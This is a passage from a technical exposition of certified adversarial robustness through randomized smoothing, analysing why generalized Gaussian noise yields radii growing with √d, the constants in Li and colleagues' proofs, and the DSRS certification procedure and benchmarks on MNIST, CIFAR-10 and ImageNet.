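This is positive because a few large values pull the mean of a gamma distribution above its median. The median of t is about m − 1/3, so M² is about σ²d(1 − 1/(3m)), while T² is about σ²d. The difference is proportional to σ²d, so its square root is proportional to σ√d. This growth with √d comes entirely from the gap between the mean and the median.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use m = 4. With P_con = 0.5, the ball holds 56.7% of the smoothing noise before any shift, and we can keep shifting until that share falls to 50%. A shift of 0.02σ√d lowers it by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the theorem uses very little of the 6.7 points available.

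### Where 0.02 comes from

Li and colleagues replace the exact distributions with round numbers that hold for every allowed k. With r = 0.02σ√d, their argument is as follows.

1. The cosine v is at most 0.2 with probability at least 0.999.
2. If v ≤ 0.2, the shifted noise lands in the ball whenever ‖ε‖² + 0.4r‖ε‖ + r² ≤ T², which is the same as ‖ε‖ ≤ √(T² − 0.96r²) − 0.2r.
3. T² is at least 0.99σ²d. Putting in r = 0.02σ√d makes the right-hand side at least 0.9907σ√d, so all noise with ‖ε‖² ≤ 0.98σ²d lands in the ball. In terms of the gamma variable, this means t ≤ 0.98m.
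4. For each of the thirty values of m, the probability that t ≤ 0.98m is at least 0.5033. It is 0.678 at m = 0.5 and falls steadily to 0.5033 at m = 15.
5. Length and direction are independent, so V(r) is at least 0.999 × 0.5033, which is above one half.

(The product needs a probability of at least 0.5/0.999 = 0.5005 in the fourth step. Li and colleagues print 0.5001, a slip that does no harm because every value in their list is large enough.)

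The fourth step limits m to 15. As m grows, the gamma distribution becomes more symmetric and its median approaches its mean in relative terms. At m = 16 the probability is still sufficient, but at m = 16.5 it is only 0.5002, which is too low for the argument to hold.

Shu and colleagues repeat the proof with 0.02, 0.6 (the value of (1 + v)/2 when v = 0.2), 0.99 and 0.999 as adjustable parameters, and give a binary search for the largest constant that can replace 0.02. With the other three numbers and the noise unchanged, this constant is 0.028 at m = 15 and 0.137 at m = 4. So 0.02 is roughly the largest constant the proof allows at the least favourable m, rounded down.

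Even 0.137 is less than half of 0.286, the value the integral gives at m = 4. Most of the loss comes from allowing v to be as large as 0.2. On ImageNet the standard deviation of v is 0.0026, so the proof allows for values of v up to 78 standard deviations from the mean.

### How large d has to be

Two of these steps need a large d, and Li and colleagues justify both with Chebyshev's inequality. For the cosine, the inequality bounds the probability that v exceeds 0.2 by 25/d, which is at most 0.001 once d ≥ 25,000. For the ball, it gives T ≥ 0.995σ√d, or equivalently T² ≥ 0.99σ²d, once d reaches the threshold given earlier, 20,000/P_con. "Sufficiently large" therefore means at least 40,000 dimensions at P_con = 0.5 and at least 200,000 at P_con = 0.1, which is more than ImageNet has.

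These thresholds depend on the constants chosen in the proof, and other round numbers lower them considerably. At m = 4 and P_con = 0.5, we can let v go up to 0.8 with probability 0.995 and require only T² ≥ 0.955σ²d. The same argument still proves a radius of 0.02σ√d, and Chebyshev's inequality justifies it from about 2,000 dimensions, which is enough for CIFAR-10.

Exact quantiles of the Beta distribution give an even lower threshold, with v below 0.2 with probability 0.999 from d = 236 onwards. This is about a hundredth of the Chebyshev threshold. A normal approximation gives nearly the same figure, since v√d is approximately standard normal. Shu and colleagues find that the two distribution functions differ by at most 0.00014 at d = 1,000. For the ball, the exact formula for T replaces Chebyshev's inequality.

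The table gives the smallest P_con at which the bound 0.02σ√d follows. The last column is calculated from V(r) itself rather than the round numbers, with m set to 12 for MNIST, 6 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Chebyshev's inequality | Same steps, exact quantiles | V(r) evaluated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | never | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | never | 0.35 | 0.015 |
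| ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.003 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

At P_con = 0.5, the usual choice in numerical examples, the bound therefore holds on all three datasets, even though the published proof covers only ImageNet. Anyone applying the theorem to smaller images should evaluate V(r) instead of relying on the phrase "sufficiently large".

### What the bound is worth

The next table uses σ = 0.5. The third column gives the P_A at which ordinary Gaussian smoothing would certify the same radius as the theorem, and the last column gives the largest r with V(r) ≥ 1/2, for P_con = 0.5 and the values of m above.

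| Dataset | 0.02σ√d | P_A needed by ordinary smoothing | Largest r with V(r) ≥ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.28 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 55.5 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing can certify the theorem's radius without any concentration assumption if the network gives the true class on 71% of noisy digits or 87% of noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. To certify the theorem's radius on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing would need more than 10¹⁵ noisy copies of the image, all classified correctly.

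Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies a radius of at most 3.8σ, far less than the length of the noise. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) also describes this mismatch. The bound 0.02σ√d exceeds 3.8σ only when d is above about 36,000, which corresponds to a colour image of at least 110 × 110 pixels. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images are too small (the bound for TinyImageNet is 2.2σ). For ImageNet the bound is 7.8σ, about twice what ordinary smoothing can certify.

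The figure of 36,000 depends on the loose constant, though. Evaluating V(r) directly gives 4.6σ on MNIST, which is already above the ceiling. The comparison also unfairly favours the theorem, because the ceiling on ordinary smoothing comes from counting a finite number of samples, whereas the theorem's Q_A = 1 comes from the assumption. A Q_A estimated from samples supports a much smaller radius.

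Comparing the theorem with the limits on certificates that use P_A alone is a fairer test of what Q_A adds, because those limits hold even if P_A is known exactly. Suppose f is right inside the ball and wrong outside. For noise symmetric about the origin, Wu and colleagues' bound then limits any certificate based on P_A alone to 5T/√d, or about 5σ. (Their bound assumes a continuous density, and the generalized Gaussian's is infinite at the centre, but flattening the spike over a small enough ball changes the probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount.) Xia and colleagues, who smooth two halves of the image separately, derive a corresponding limit for their own method, which is about 7.1σ when both halves use Gaussian noise. The theorem's 7.8σ on ImageNet can exceed both limits because Q_A = 1 rules out the bad classifiers that those limits depend on.

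In the ℓ∞ norm, dividing by √d gives a bound of 0.02σ in any dimension. At σ = 0.5 this is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 256, and covering the standard benchmark attack of 8 levels would require σ to be about 1.6. The variance per pixel stays at σ² here, without the growth that Blum and colleagues proved necessary, because the guarantee covers only classifiers with the property.

### Why the rate cannot be better than √d

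Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with diagonal √d, so any two are at most √d apart. If the smoothed classifier gives two images different classes, the certified balls around them cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the images. On ImageNet, the average of the two radii is therefore at most 194. If a radius grew faster than √d, the certified ball would contain every image once d was large enough, so the smoothed classifier would give all images the same class.

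Li and colleagues make this point in the ℓ∞ norm. If the ℓ2 radius grew faster than √d, the ℓ∞ radius would grow without limit, although no two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel. They conclude that the √d rate is optimal for bounded inputs. The argument constrains the constant only loosely. At σ = 0.5 the theorem gives a radius of 0.01√d, but an average radius of up to 0.5√d would still fit in the cube.

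For a fixed σ, the same limit applies even when inputs are unbounded. Take the earlier classifier, which is right inside the ball and wrong outside. If the noise is shifted by more than T, its centre lies outside the ball, so some plane through that centre has the whole ball on one side. Symmetric noise puts at most half of its probability on either side of such a plane, so the ball holds at most half. The property alone therefore cannot certify a radius beyond T, which is about σ√d, whatever symmetric noise is used for smoothing.

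## Choosing the smoothing noise

The length of the smoothing noise determines how much of the distance T a certificate covers. With Gaussian noise, the certificate covers little of T because nearly all of the noise lies at the surface of the ball where the base classifier is correct, so a modest shift moves most of it outside.

### Gaussian noise at the edge of the ball

Take a classifier that is right inside the ball and wrong everywhere outside it, and smooth it with Gaussian noise of the same σ. A shift of length r adds about r² to the squared length of nearly every noise vector. The squared length has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d), so T² exceeds the mean by only about Φ⁻¹(P_con)·σ²√(2d). Once r² is larger than this margin, more than half of the shifted noise lies outside the ball. For P_con above one half, the true class therefore keeps its majority up to

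r ≈ σ · (2d)^(1/4) · √Φ⁻¹(P_con).

It has no majority even at x when P_con is one half or less. On ImageNet with P_con = 0.9, the formula gives a radius of 26.5σ, or 7% of T. This radius grows only as d^(1/4), so it becomes a smaller fraction of T as the dimension d increases.

The table shows how much of the shifted noise stays in that ImageNet ball. The last column uses generalized Gaussian noise with d/2 − k = 4, the setting Li and colleagues use for ImageNet.

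| Length of shift | Gaussian | Generalized Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 57.0% |
| 0.02σ√d | 88% | 57.0% |
| 0.05σ√d | 72% | 56.8% |
| 0.1σ√d | 7% | 56.2% |
| 0.2σ√d | below 10⁻²⁰ | 53.8% |
| 0.3σ√d | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 49.7% |

Gaussian noise starts with a much larger share inside the ball than the generalized Gaussian, but loses nearly all of it between 0.05σ√d and 0.2σ√d. The generalized Gaussian's share starts only a little above one half but stays there until almost 0.3σ√d.

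### The impossibility theorem for fixed k

Li and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise cannot give a radius proportional to √d. They assume that f has (σ, P_con)-concentration at x and that its P_A under Gaussian noise of level σ equals P_con, which is below 1. This means f is wrong almost everywhere outside the concentration ball, because the ball accounts for all of P_A. They also assume that the smoothing noise is generalized Gaussian with the same σ and a k that stays fixed as d grows. Ordinary Gaussian noise is the case k = 0. Under these assumptions, for every constant c > 0, no method can certify a radius of cσ√d once d is large enough.

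The proof shows that the smoothed classifier itself can change its answer at that distance, so a cleverer method would have nothing more to find. Let the shift have length cσ√d, and let a = c²/8. Chebyshev's inequality gives three facts for large d:

1. The squared length of the noise is below (1 − a) times its mean with probability at most 0.48/0.99.
2. T² is at most (1 + a)σ²d.
3. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the shift is below −c/4 with probability at most 0.01.

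The shift adds c²σ²d to the squared length. The ball has at most an eighth of that to spare, and noise pointing slightly against the shift recovers about half of it at most. So unless the cosine is below −c/4, a noise vector can stay in the ball only if its squared length was below (1 − a) times the mean to begin with. The true class therefore has probability at most 0.99 × 0.48/0.99 + 0.01 = 0.49 at the shifted point. (This argument needs c ≤ √(8/7). For larger c, a shift of √(8/7)·σ√d already does the damage.)

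With two classes, a probability of 0.49 for the true class means that the answer has changed. With more classes, the errors could be split among several wrong answers, so the true class could still win, and Li and colleagues say only that some other class may win. But the probability of the true class goes to zero as d grows, so for any fixed number of classes, some wrong class becomes more likely than the true one once d is large enough.

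The impossibility theorem applies only in very high dimensions. For c = 0.02 and P_con = 0.9, the Chebyshev steps require about 8 billion dimensions, although the d^(1/4) formula puts the actual crossing near 20 million, the size of a colour image of about 2,600 × 2,600 pixels. On ImageNet at P_con = 0.9, the Gaussian-smoothed classifier has a true radius of 0.068σ√d, more than three times the 0.02σ√d that the positive theorem guarantees for the generalized Gaussian. The impossibility theorem describes the trend with dimension, while at the size of current benchmarks Gaussian noise is worse than the generalized Gaussian by a factor of about four.

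### What k does to the length

The generalized Gaussian comes from *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which had the different goal of improving certificates that use P_A alone. The paper's lower bound on the smoothed classifier's probability of giving the true class after a shift has two parts. One raises the bound when the noise keeps P_A high, and the other lowers it when shifting the noise changes its distribution a lot. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concluded that good noise should lie close to the original image and have a long tail, and that Gaussian noise in high dimension has neither property.

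Zhang and colleagues trace the thin shell to the factor s^(d−1) in the density of the length s, which outweighs the high noise density near the centre. Their remedy is to divide the noise density by a power of the length, which cancels most of this factor. (The power that they call k is 2k in the notation used here.)

After this division, the length of the noise vector is distributed like that of a Gaussian vector in d − 2k dimensions, scaled so that its mean square is still σ²d. On ImageNet with d/2 − k = 4, the noise can still point in any direction in the 150,528-dimensional space, but its length varies as much, relative to its mean, as that of an eight-dimensional Gaussian vector.

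A fixed k cannot keep the length spread out as d grows. With m = d/2 − k as before, the squared length has a relative spread of 1/√m. On ImageNet, raising k from 0 to 1,000 lowers m from 75,264 to 74,264, which increases the spread only from 0.365% to 0.367%. k must therefore grow with d so that m stays bounded.

### The limit formula

The previous section gave the approximation r ≈ √(T² − M²), where M is the median noise length. In the limit of high dimension it becomes exact, because the cosine v of the angle between noise and shift tends to zero and T²/(σ²d) tends to 1 for every P_con strictly between 0 and 1. The shifted noise then stays in the ball when

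‖ε‖² + r² ≤ σ²d.

Let h be the median of ‖ε‖² divided by its mean σ²d. At least half of the noise satisfies the condition up to

r ≈ σ√d · √(1 − h).

The derivation uses only the uniform direction of the noise and its mean squared length, so it holds for any such noise, including noise outside the Gaussian families.

For the generalized Gaussian, h is the median of a Gamma(m, 1) variable divided by m. The table also gives the share of the noise that lies in the ball before any shift, again in the limit.

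| m = d/2 − k | Share in the ball | h | √(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.455 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.693 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.839 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.918 | 0.286 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.945 | 0.234 |
| 12 | 54% | 0.972 | 0.166 |
| 15 | 53% | 0.978 | 0.149 |

At m = 4 the limit is 0.29σ√d, about fourteen times the theorem's 0.02σ√d. Even at m = 15, the least favourable value the theorem allows, the limit is seven times the theorem's value. When m is large but still far below d, h is close to 1 − 1/(3m), so the radius is about σ√(d/(3m)). In the case between the two theorems, where both k and m grow with d, the radius may therefore still increase, but more slowly than √d.

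The formula is accurate at ordinary image sizes. With P_con = 0.5 and the values of m that Li and colleagues use, it gives 4.7σ on MNIST, 13.0σ on CIFAR-10 and 111.1σ on ImageNet. The exact integral V(r) gives 4.6σ, 13.0σ and 111.1σ.

The limit does not depend on P_con. If a classifier is right on the shortest 1% of Gaussian noise vectors and wrong on the other 99%, the true class loses the vote at x under Gaussian smoothing. On ImageNet, the same classifier is right on 56% of generalized Gaussian noise vectors with m = 4, so its smoothed version gives the true class and has a radius near 0.29σ√d.

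The drawback is a close vote. At a shift of 0.2σ√d, the true class in the earlier ImageNet example has 53.8% of the noisy copies. A deployed system would need about 1,600 copies to distinguish this from a tie with an error rate of 0.1%. A smaller m increases both the margin and the radius, so under the exact property m should be as small as possible. The values 12, 6 and 4 that Li and colleagues chose for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all give a smaller radius than the theory allows.

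### Lowering the noise level instead

Both theorems use the same σ for the smoothing noise and for the ball, but the concentration property does not require this. Suppose that f is right in a ball of radius σ√d and we smooth it with Gaussian noise of a lower level s. The noise length is then close to s√d, and the limiting radius is

r ≈ √d · √(σ² − s²).

At s = 0.958σ this equals 0.286σ√d. Reducing the Gaussian noise level by about 4% therefore increases the radius as much as switching to a generalized Gaussian with m = 4. The weaker Gaussian noise also gives a much clearer vote. On ImageNet, at a shift of 0.2σ√d, practically all of it is still in the ball, compared with 54% of the generalized Gaussian noise. Lowering s further brings the radius closer to T. With no noise, f itself is right at almost every point out to T.

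Li and colleagues present the impossibility theorem as further evidence that the generalized Gaussian is superior. This evidence holds when σ is fixed, as it usually is when the literature compares noise distributions. But the certificate requires a typical noise length clearly below T, and spreading the lengths widely at a constant mean squared length is only one way to get it. Gaussian noise can also give a radius proportional to √d if the noise level can be chosen freely and the exact property holds at a slightly higher σ.

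### Changing the exponent

The other parameter that affects the length is the exponent η. Zhang and colleagues had already left the exponent free when they first wrote down their family, but set it to 2 for ℓ2 certificates. Shu and colleagues study noise with density proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) · exp(−‖ε‖^η / 2σ_g^η),

where they choose the scale σ_g to keep the mean squared length at σ²d. Under the original concentration property, their main theorem covers d − 2k from 1 to 30 and η equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/50, and gives a certified radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d.

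The proof repeats the argument for η = 2, with a table of 1,500 gamma probabilities instead of thirty. The theorem's title refers to all exponents between 0 and 2, but the table stops at 1, and the limit formula covers exponents between 1 and 2. Shu and colleagues also tried exponents from 0.02 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and found no failure.

To apply it, let a = (d − 2k)/η and let u follow the Gamma(a, 1) distribution. The noise length is σ_g(2u)^(1/η), and substituting the value of σ_g gives

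h = (median of u)^(2/η) · Γ(a) / Γ(a + 2/η).

Shu and colleagues use a binary search to find the constant that can replace 0.02. The search returns larger values as η falls, except at d − 2k = 1. High dimension justifies letting the safety margins in the proof shrink to zero, and the search then returns exactly √(1 − h).

The table sets d − 2k = 8, which is m = 4. The search column uses the same margins as the 0.02 proof.

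| η | √(1 − h) | Constant from the search | Median noise length on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.2σ |
| 1/4 | 0.770 | 0.645 | 248σ |
| 1/2 | 0.593 | 0.445 | 312σ |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.272 | 351σ |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.137 | 372σ |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 383σ |
| 8 | none | none | 389σ |

Moving from η = 2 to η = 1 raises the limiting radius by half, from 0.29σ√d to 0.43σ√d. At η = 4 it falls to 0.16σ√d. At η = 8 the median squared length is 0.7% above the mean, so the ball holds only 49% of the noise even without a shift, and growth with √d is lost. For this k the change comes at η of about 7. For larger m, a useful approximation is

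1 − h ≈ (1/η − 1/6) / m,

which reaches zero at η = 6. It also shows that the exponent cannot replace k. With k = 0, m is d/2, so 1 − h shrinks like 1/d for any fixed η below 6 and the radius does not grow like √d.

Shu and colleagues also solve the certification problem numerically for a perfectly concentrated classifier, with σ = 1 and d/2 − k = 5. The radius again falls as η rises.

The last column of the table explains the gain from small exponents. Reducing η moves most of the noisy copies closer to x, while a few extremely long noise vectors keep the mean squared length at σ²d. At η = 1/50, half of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph lie within 1.2σ of the original, compared with 388σ for the usual Gaussian noise. Half of the votes then come from images almost identical to x, and the radius approaches T for the same reason as when s is lowered. The gain therefore depends heavily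 on f being right throughout the ball. Trained networks do not fully meet this condition, and Shu and colleagues find that larger exponents certify more on them.

In their appendix, Shu and colleagues prove a second bound, which assumes (σ, p, η)-concentration with the same exponent as the smoothing noise:

r ≥ 0.02 · σ_s · d^(1/η).

As with T earlier, the growth only looks faster than √d, because σ_s depends on d too. It is close to (η/2)^(1/η)·σ·d^(1/2 − 1/η), so the bound becomes

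r ≥ 0.02 · (η/2)^(1/η) · σ√d,

and Shu and colleagues accordingly call the two bounds fundamentally equivalent. They have the same rate but very different constants. The second bound is 0.01σ√d at η = 1 and 0.00125σ√d at η = 1/2. At η = 1/50 the factor (η/2)^(1/η) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the guaranteed radius is effectively zero. The weakness lies in the bound and not in the noise: the ball in the new assumption still has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit formula gives the same radii as in the table.

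## Certifying when the property holds only approximately

The radii so far assume Q_A = 1, which no finite number of samples can confirm for a trained network. DSRS therefore estimates Q_A from samples, as it does P_A, and certifies the radius that the two estimates support. Because this certificate does not assume the concentration property, it remains valid for a network that errs often inside the ball, although the low Q_A gives a small radius.

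Once errors inside the ball have positive probability, it matters which noise one uses to count them. Take an ImageNet classifier that is right out to 386σ and wrong between 386σ and 388σ, where the concentration ball for P_con = 0.5 ends. Among Gaussian noise vectors that stay in the ball, 99.5% fall in that outer layer. For generalized Gaussian noise with d/2 − k = 4, only 1.4% do. A relaxed version of the property therefore has to name its noise:

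P( f(x + ε) ≠ y ) ≤ q, where ε follows the second noise distribution, restricted to lengths up to T.

The left-hand side is the exception mass, which equals 1 − Q_A.

### The procedure

Li and colleagues certify one image as follows, with a total error probability of 0.001.

1. Run the base classifier on 50,000 copies of the image with smoothing noise. Compute an interval that contains P_A with probability 99.95%.
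2. Choose T from the lower end of that interval.
3. Run the base classifier on 50,000 fresh copies, using smoothing noise restricted to lengths up to T. Compute an interval that contains Q_A with probability 99.95%. Both intervals are then correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. For a trial radius r, find the pair (P_A, Q_A) within the two intervals that allows the most damage.
5. For that pair, compute the smallest probability that the true class can have at distance r. If it exceeds one half, r is certified.
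6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 in a binary search for the largest certified r.

The rule for T in step 2 first picks the share p of the smoothing noise that the ball should hold. If P_low is the lower end of the first interval,

p = max(0.5, 0.2 − 0.08·ln(1 − P_low)),

T = σ√(d·G_m⁻¹(p)/m), with m = d/2 − k,

where G_m is the distribution function of Gamma(m, 1). The share stays at 0.5 until P_low reaches 0.976 and rises to about 0.9 after a perfect first run. On ImageNet with m = 4, T therefore runs from 372σ to about 500σ. Li and colleagues fitted the rule to 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images by trying values of p from 0.1 to 0.9 and recording which gave the largest radius. They also tried a gradient-based search for the best T on each image, which took longer and did no better: at radius 2.0 on MNIST it certified 30.5% of images, against 30.9% for the rule. Choosing T separately for each image does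 not invalidate the certificate, because step 3 uses fresh samples.

The procedure has one exception on ImageNet. If the network classifies all 50,000 copies in step 1 correctly, the remaining 50,000 copies also get ordinary smoothing noise, and the image receives a Neyman-Pearson certificate. Li and colleagues found that when P_A is already very high, extra samples help more when used to estimate P_A than when drawn from a second distribution. The method therefore never measures Q_A on the images the network classifies most reliably.

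In step 4, the worst pair is usually the lower end of both intervals, but a lower Q_A is not always worse. For a given P_A, the worst classifier under the Neyman-Pearson argument has some particular Q_A, say Q*. A measured Q_A equal to Q* rules out nothing. A value on either side of Q* excludes that classifier and raises the guaranteed probability. The search for the worst pair uses this fact:

- Compute Q* for the lower end of the P_A interval. If Q* lies above the lower end of the Q_A interval, use the lowest P_A together with Q*, or with the upper end of the Q_A interval if Q* lies beyond it.
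- Otherwise, use the lowest Q_A. Then compute the P_A of the classifier that is worst for that Q_A alone, and take the nearest value in the P_A interval.

Each computation involves only one constraint, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it directly.

### Strong duality and the two thresholds

Step 5 is a minimisation over all base classifiers that have the given P_A and Q_A, with one unknown for every possible noise vector. Its dual problem has only two unknowns, λ₁ and λ₂. Let p be the density of the smoothing noise and q the density of the second noise, and let S be the set of noise vectors z with

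p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z).

For any choice of λ₁ and λ₂, every allowed classifier gives the true class at x + δ with probability at least

P_δ(S) + λ₁(P_A − P(S)) + λ₂(Q_A − Q(S)),

where P, Q and P_δ are probabilities under the smoothing noise, the second noise and the shifted smoothing noise. Now choose λ₁ and λ₂ so that S has probability exactly P_A under the smoothing noise and Q_A under the second. The last two terms vanish, leaving P_δ(S). A classifier that is right exactly on S is itself one of the allowed classifiers, so the bound is attained. The minimum and the dual value are therefore equal, a result known as strong duality.

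The lower bound makes the certificate valid. The equality means that the bound is tight, so with two classes, no other method could certify a larger radius from the same P_A and Q_A.

For a second noise that is the smoothing noise cut off at T, the two unknowns separate. Inside the ball q equals νp, where ν is 1 divided by the share of smoothing noise that the ball holds, and outside the ball q is zero. The worst classifier therefore compares the density ratio p(z − δ)/p(z) with one threshold inside the ball, λ₁ + νλ₂, and another outside it, λ₁. Q_A alone fixes the inner threshold. The outer one follows from P_A − Q_A/ν, the probability that the noise lands outside the ball and f is right. Both probabilities rise with their thresholds, so two binary searches find them. (Anyone implementing this should note that the main theorem prints ν as the ball's share itself. The proof uses the reciprocal,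 which is correct.)

Every probability is a one-dimensional integral of the same kind as V(r). The only other function needed is the Lambert W function, which solves w·exp(w) = x for w. For a given noise length, it converts the threshold on the density ratio into a threshold on the angle between noise and shift. Li and colleagues allow for an integration error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and round the search results so that any error makes the final probability too low.

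### A worked case

Suppose the base classifier gives the true class on 45,000 of the first 50,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph, again with d/2 − k = 4. The lower bound on P_A is then 0.895. The rule sets p = 0.5, so ν = 2 and T = 372σ.

If the second run has no errors, the lower end for Q_A is 0.99985 and the certified radius is about 1.9σ. With 500 errors in the second run, the radius falls to about 1.4σ. With 5,000 errors, the network errs as often inside the ball as it does overall, so the second measurement does not increase the radius. The radius is then slightly below the 1.15σ that the Neyman-Pearson certificate gives when it uses all 100,000 copies to estimate P_A.

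So a perfect second run gains 70% in this case, but an error rate of 1% inside the ball removes two thirds of that gain. Under the exact property, the same kind of noise gave 111σ.

### What a perfect run leaves open

If all 50,000 samples in the second run are right, the lower bound on Q_A at level 0.0005 is

0.0005^(1/50000) ≈ 0.99985.

An exception mass of up to about 0.00015 remains possible, which is enough to stop the radius from growing with √d.

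Li and colleagues simulate this with σ = 1, P_con = 0.5 and P_A = 0.6. They set Q_A to 0.001^(1/N), the lower bound that N correct samples would give at level 0.001, and compute the radius for increasing dimension d. With Q_A = 1, the radius grows like √d. With a finite N, sampling error quickly suppresses this growth, but the radius stays above the Neyman-Pearson radius and increases with N.

As the dimension grows, the radius in this simulation approaches a constant. The table gives this limit for d/2 − k = 4, where the Neyman-Pearson radius is 0.23σ even if P_A is known exactly.

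| Correct samples N | Possible exception mass | Limiting radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4σ |
| 100,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2σ |

At MNIST's 784 dimensions, the radius is already within a few per cent of these values. The second measurement makes the radius six to ten times larger, a large gain for an image with such a low P_A. But taking ten times as many samples adds only 0.3σ to 0.5σ to the radius, and extra dimensions add almost nothing.

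The reason is again a classifier that errs on a half-space, this time inside the ball. It is wrong there wherever the noise component along δ exceeds h. Within the ball, that component has a standard deviation of at most about T/√d, or σ, in any dimension. With h = 3.6σ, the exception mass is therefore at most 0.00015, and 50,000 correct samples cannot rule this classifier out. If the input moves by 3.6σ towards the errors, half of all noisy inputs lie beyond h. With P_A = 0.6, the classifier can also be wrong almost everywhere outside the ball, so the true class loses its majority. No certificate from these samples can exceed 3.6σ, whether the image has 784 or 150,528 dimensions.

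By the same argument, certifying the theorem's radius of 7.8σ on ImageNet would require an exception mass below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and so more than 10¹⁵ correctly classified samples from the second distribution. Ordinary smoothing would need about as many for that radius. DSRS makes better use of a sample of practical size, but it still needs very many samples to prove that a probability is almost exactly 1.

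Deployed systems may have to use far fewer samples, since *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes even 2,000 passes per input as often too much computation. If DSRS split 2,000 passes evenly between its two runs, the exception mass could still be as high as 0.76% after a perfect second run, about fifty times as much as in the benchmark.

### An exception mass that shrinks with dimension

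A fixed exception mass stops the growth, but one that shrinks as d increases need not. Li and colleagues repeat the simulation with exp(−d^α) in place of a fixed value, for α from 0.1 to 0.5. They report that the radius closely follows

r ≈ r_NP · d^(α/1.18),

where r_NP is the Neyman-Pearson radius. At α = 0.5 this is growth like d^0.42, somewhat slower than √d.

The paper calls exp(−d^α) the "holding probability", meaning the probability that f is right inside the ball. The simulation cannot have used this definition, because f would then be wrong on nearly all noise in the ball, which holds more than half of the smoothing noise, and P_A could not be 0.6. The paper also describes exp(−d^α) as a vanishing probability of adversarial examples, which fits only the exception mass. The simulation results support this reading too. For an exception mass of exp(−√d) at d = 1,000 and d/2 − k = 4,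 solving for the worst classifier gives a radius of about 4.1σ, close to the 4.3σ given by the fitted rule.

However, the rule is a fit to simulated values and cannot hold in very high dimension. In the half-space argument, a component exceeds h with probability at most exp(−h²/2σ²) inside the ball. An exception mass of exp(−d^α) therefore allows errors beyond h = σ√2·d^(α/2), and the radius cannot exceed this h. For any α, the fitted rule exceeds this limit once d is large enough. This could not have shown up in the simulation at α = 0.5, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot distinguish 1 − exp(−√d) from 1 beyond about 1,400 dimensions. Li and colleagues note that some of their curves stop for lack of precision, and they extend those curves with the fitted rule.

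The next table applies both formulas to ImageNet. The third column gives the number of samples, all correct, needed to lower the upper bound on the exception mass, at level 0.0005, to the value in the second column.

| α | Exception mass | Correct samples needed | Fitted rule | Upper limit on radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 200 | 0.6σ | 2.6σ |
| 0.2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 390,000 | 1.7σ | 4.7σ |
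| 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7σ | 8.5σ |
| 0.4 | 7 × 10⁻⁵² | 10⁵² | 13σ | 15σ |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁶⁹ | 36σ | 28σ |

At α = 0.5 the fitted rule exceeds the upper limit, and the worst classifier allows only about 17σ. Sampling can support the relaxed property up to about α = 0.2, where the radius is no larger than ordinary smoothing can reach on an easy image. No sample could confirm the property at α = 0.3 or more, and it might be false there without testing ever finding an error.

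### The benchmark

Li and colleagues compare DSRS with the Neyman-Pearson certificate on 1,000 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both methods certify the same classifier, smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, and use 100,000 samples per image, which DSRS divides equally between P_A and Q_A. They measure certified accuracy at radius r, the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For each r, they report the best result among noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

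With networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. Two of these three results do not use the ball. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second distribution is a generalized Gaussian with a noise level 20% lower than that of the smoothing noise, because it certified more images there than the truncated noise. A separate comparison at σ = 1 gives both versions at radius 2.0:

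| Dataset | Neyman-Pearson | DSRS, noise cut off at T | DSRS, lower noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 30.9% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% | 18.3% |

Only the middle column is relevant to concentration. Information about the ball helps on all three datasets, but it helps more than lowering the noise does only on ImageNet, where the difference is four images in a thousand.

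The gains depend strongly on the radius. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 47.0% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 3.6% to 5.7% at radius 3.0. At the smallest radii on MNIST, DSRS with σ = 1 certifies one fewer image than the Neyman-Pearson certificate because it has half as many samples to estimate P_A.

The average certified radius is the mean radius over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The next table gives it for three training methods at σ = 1. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy copies of the images, Consistency also rewards similar outputs on different noisy copies of the same image, and SmoothMix trains on mixtures of images.

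| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
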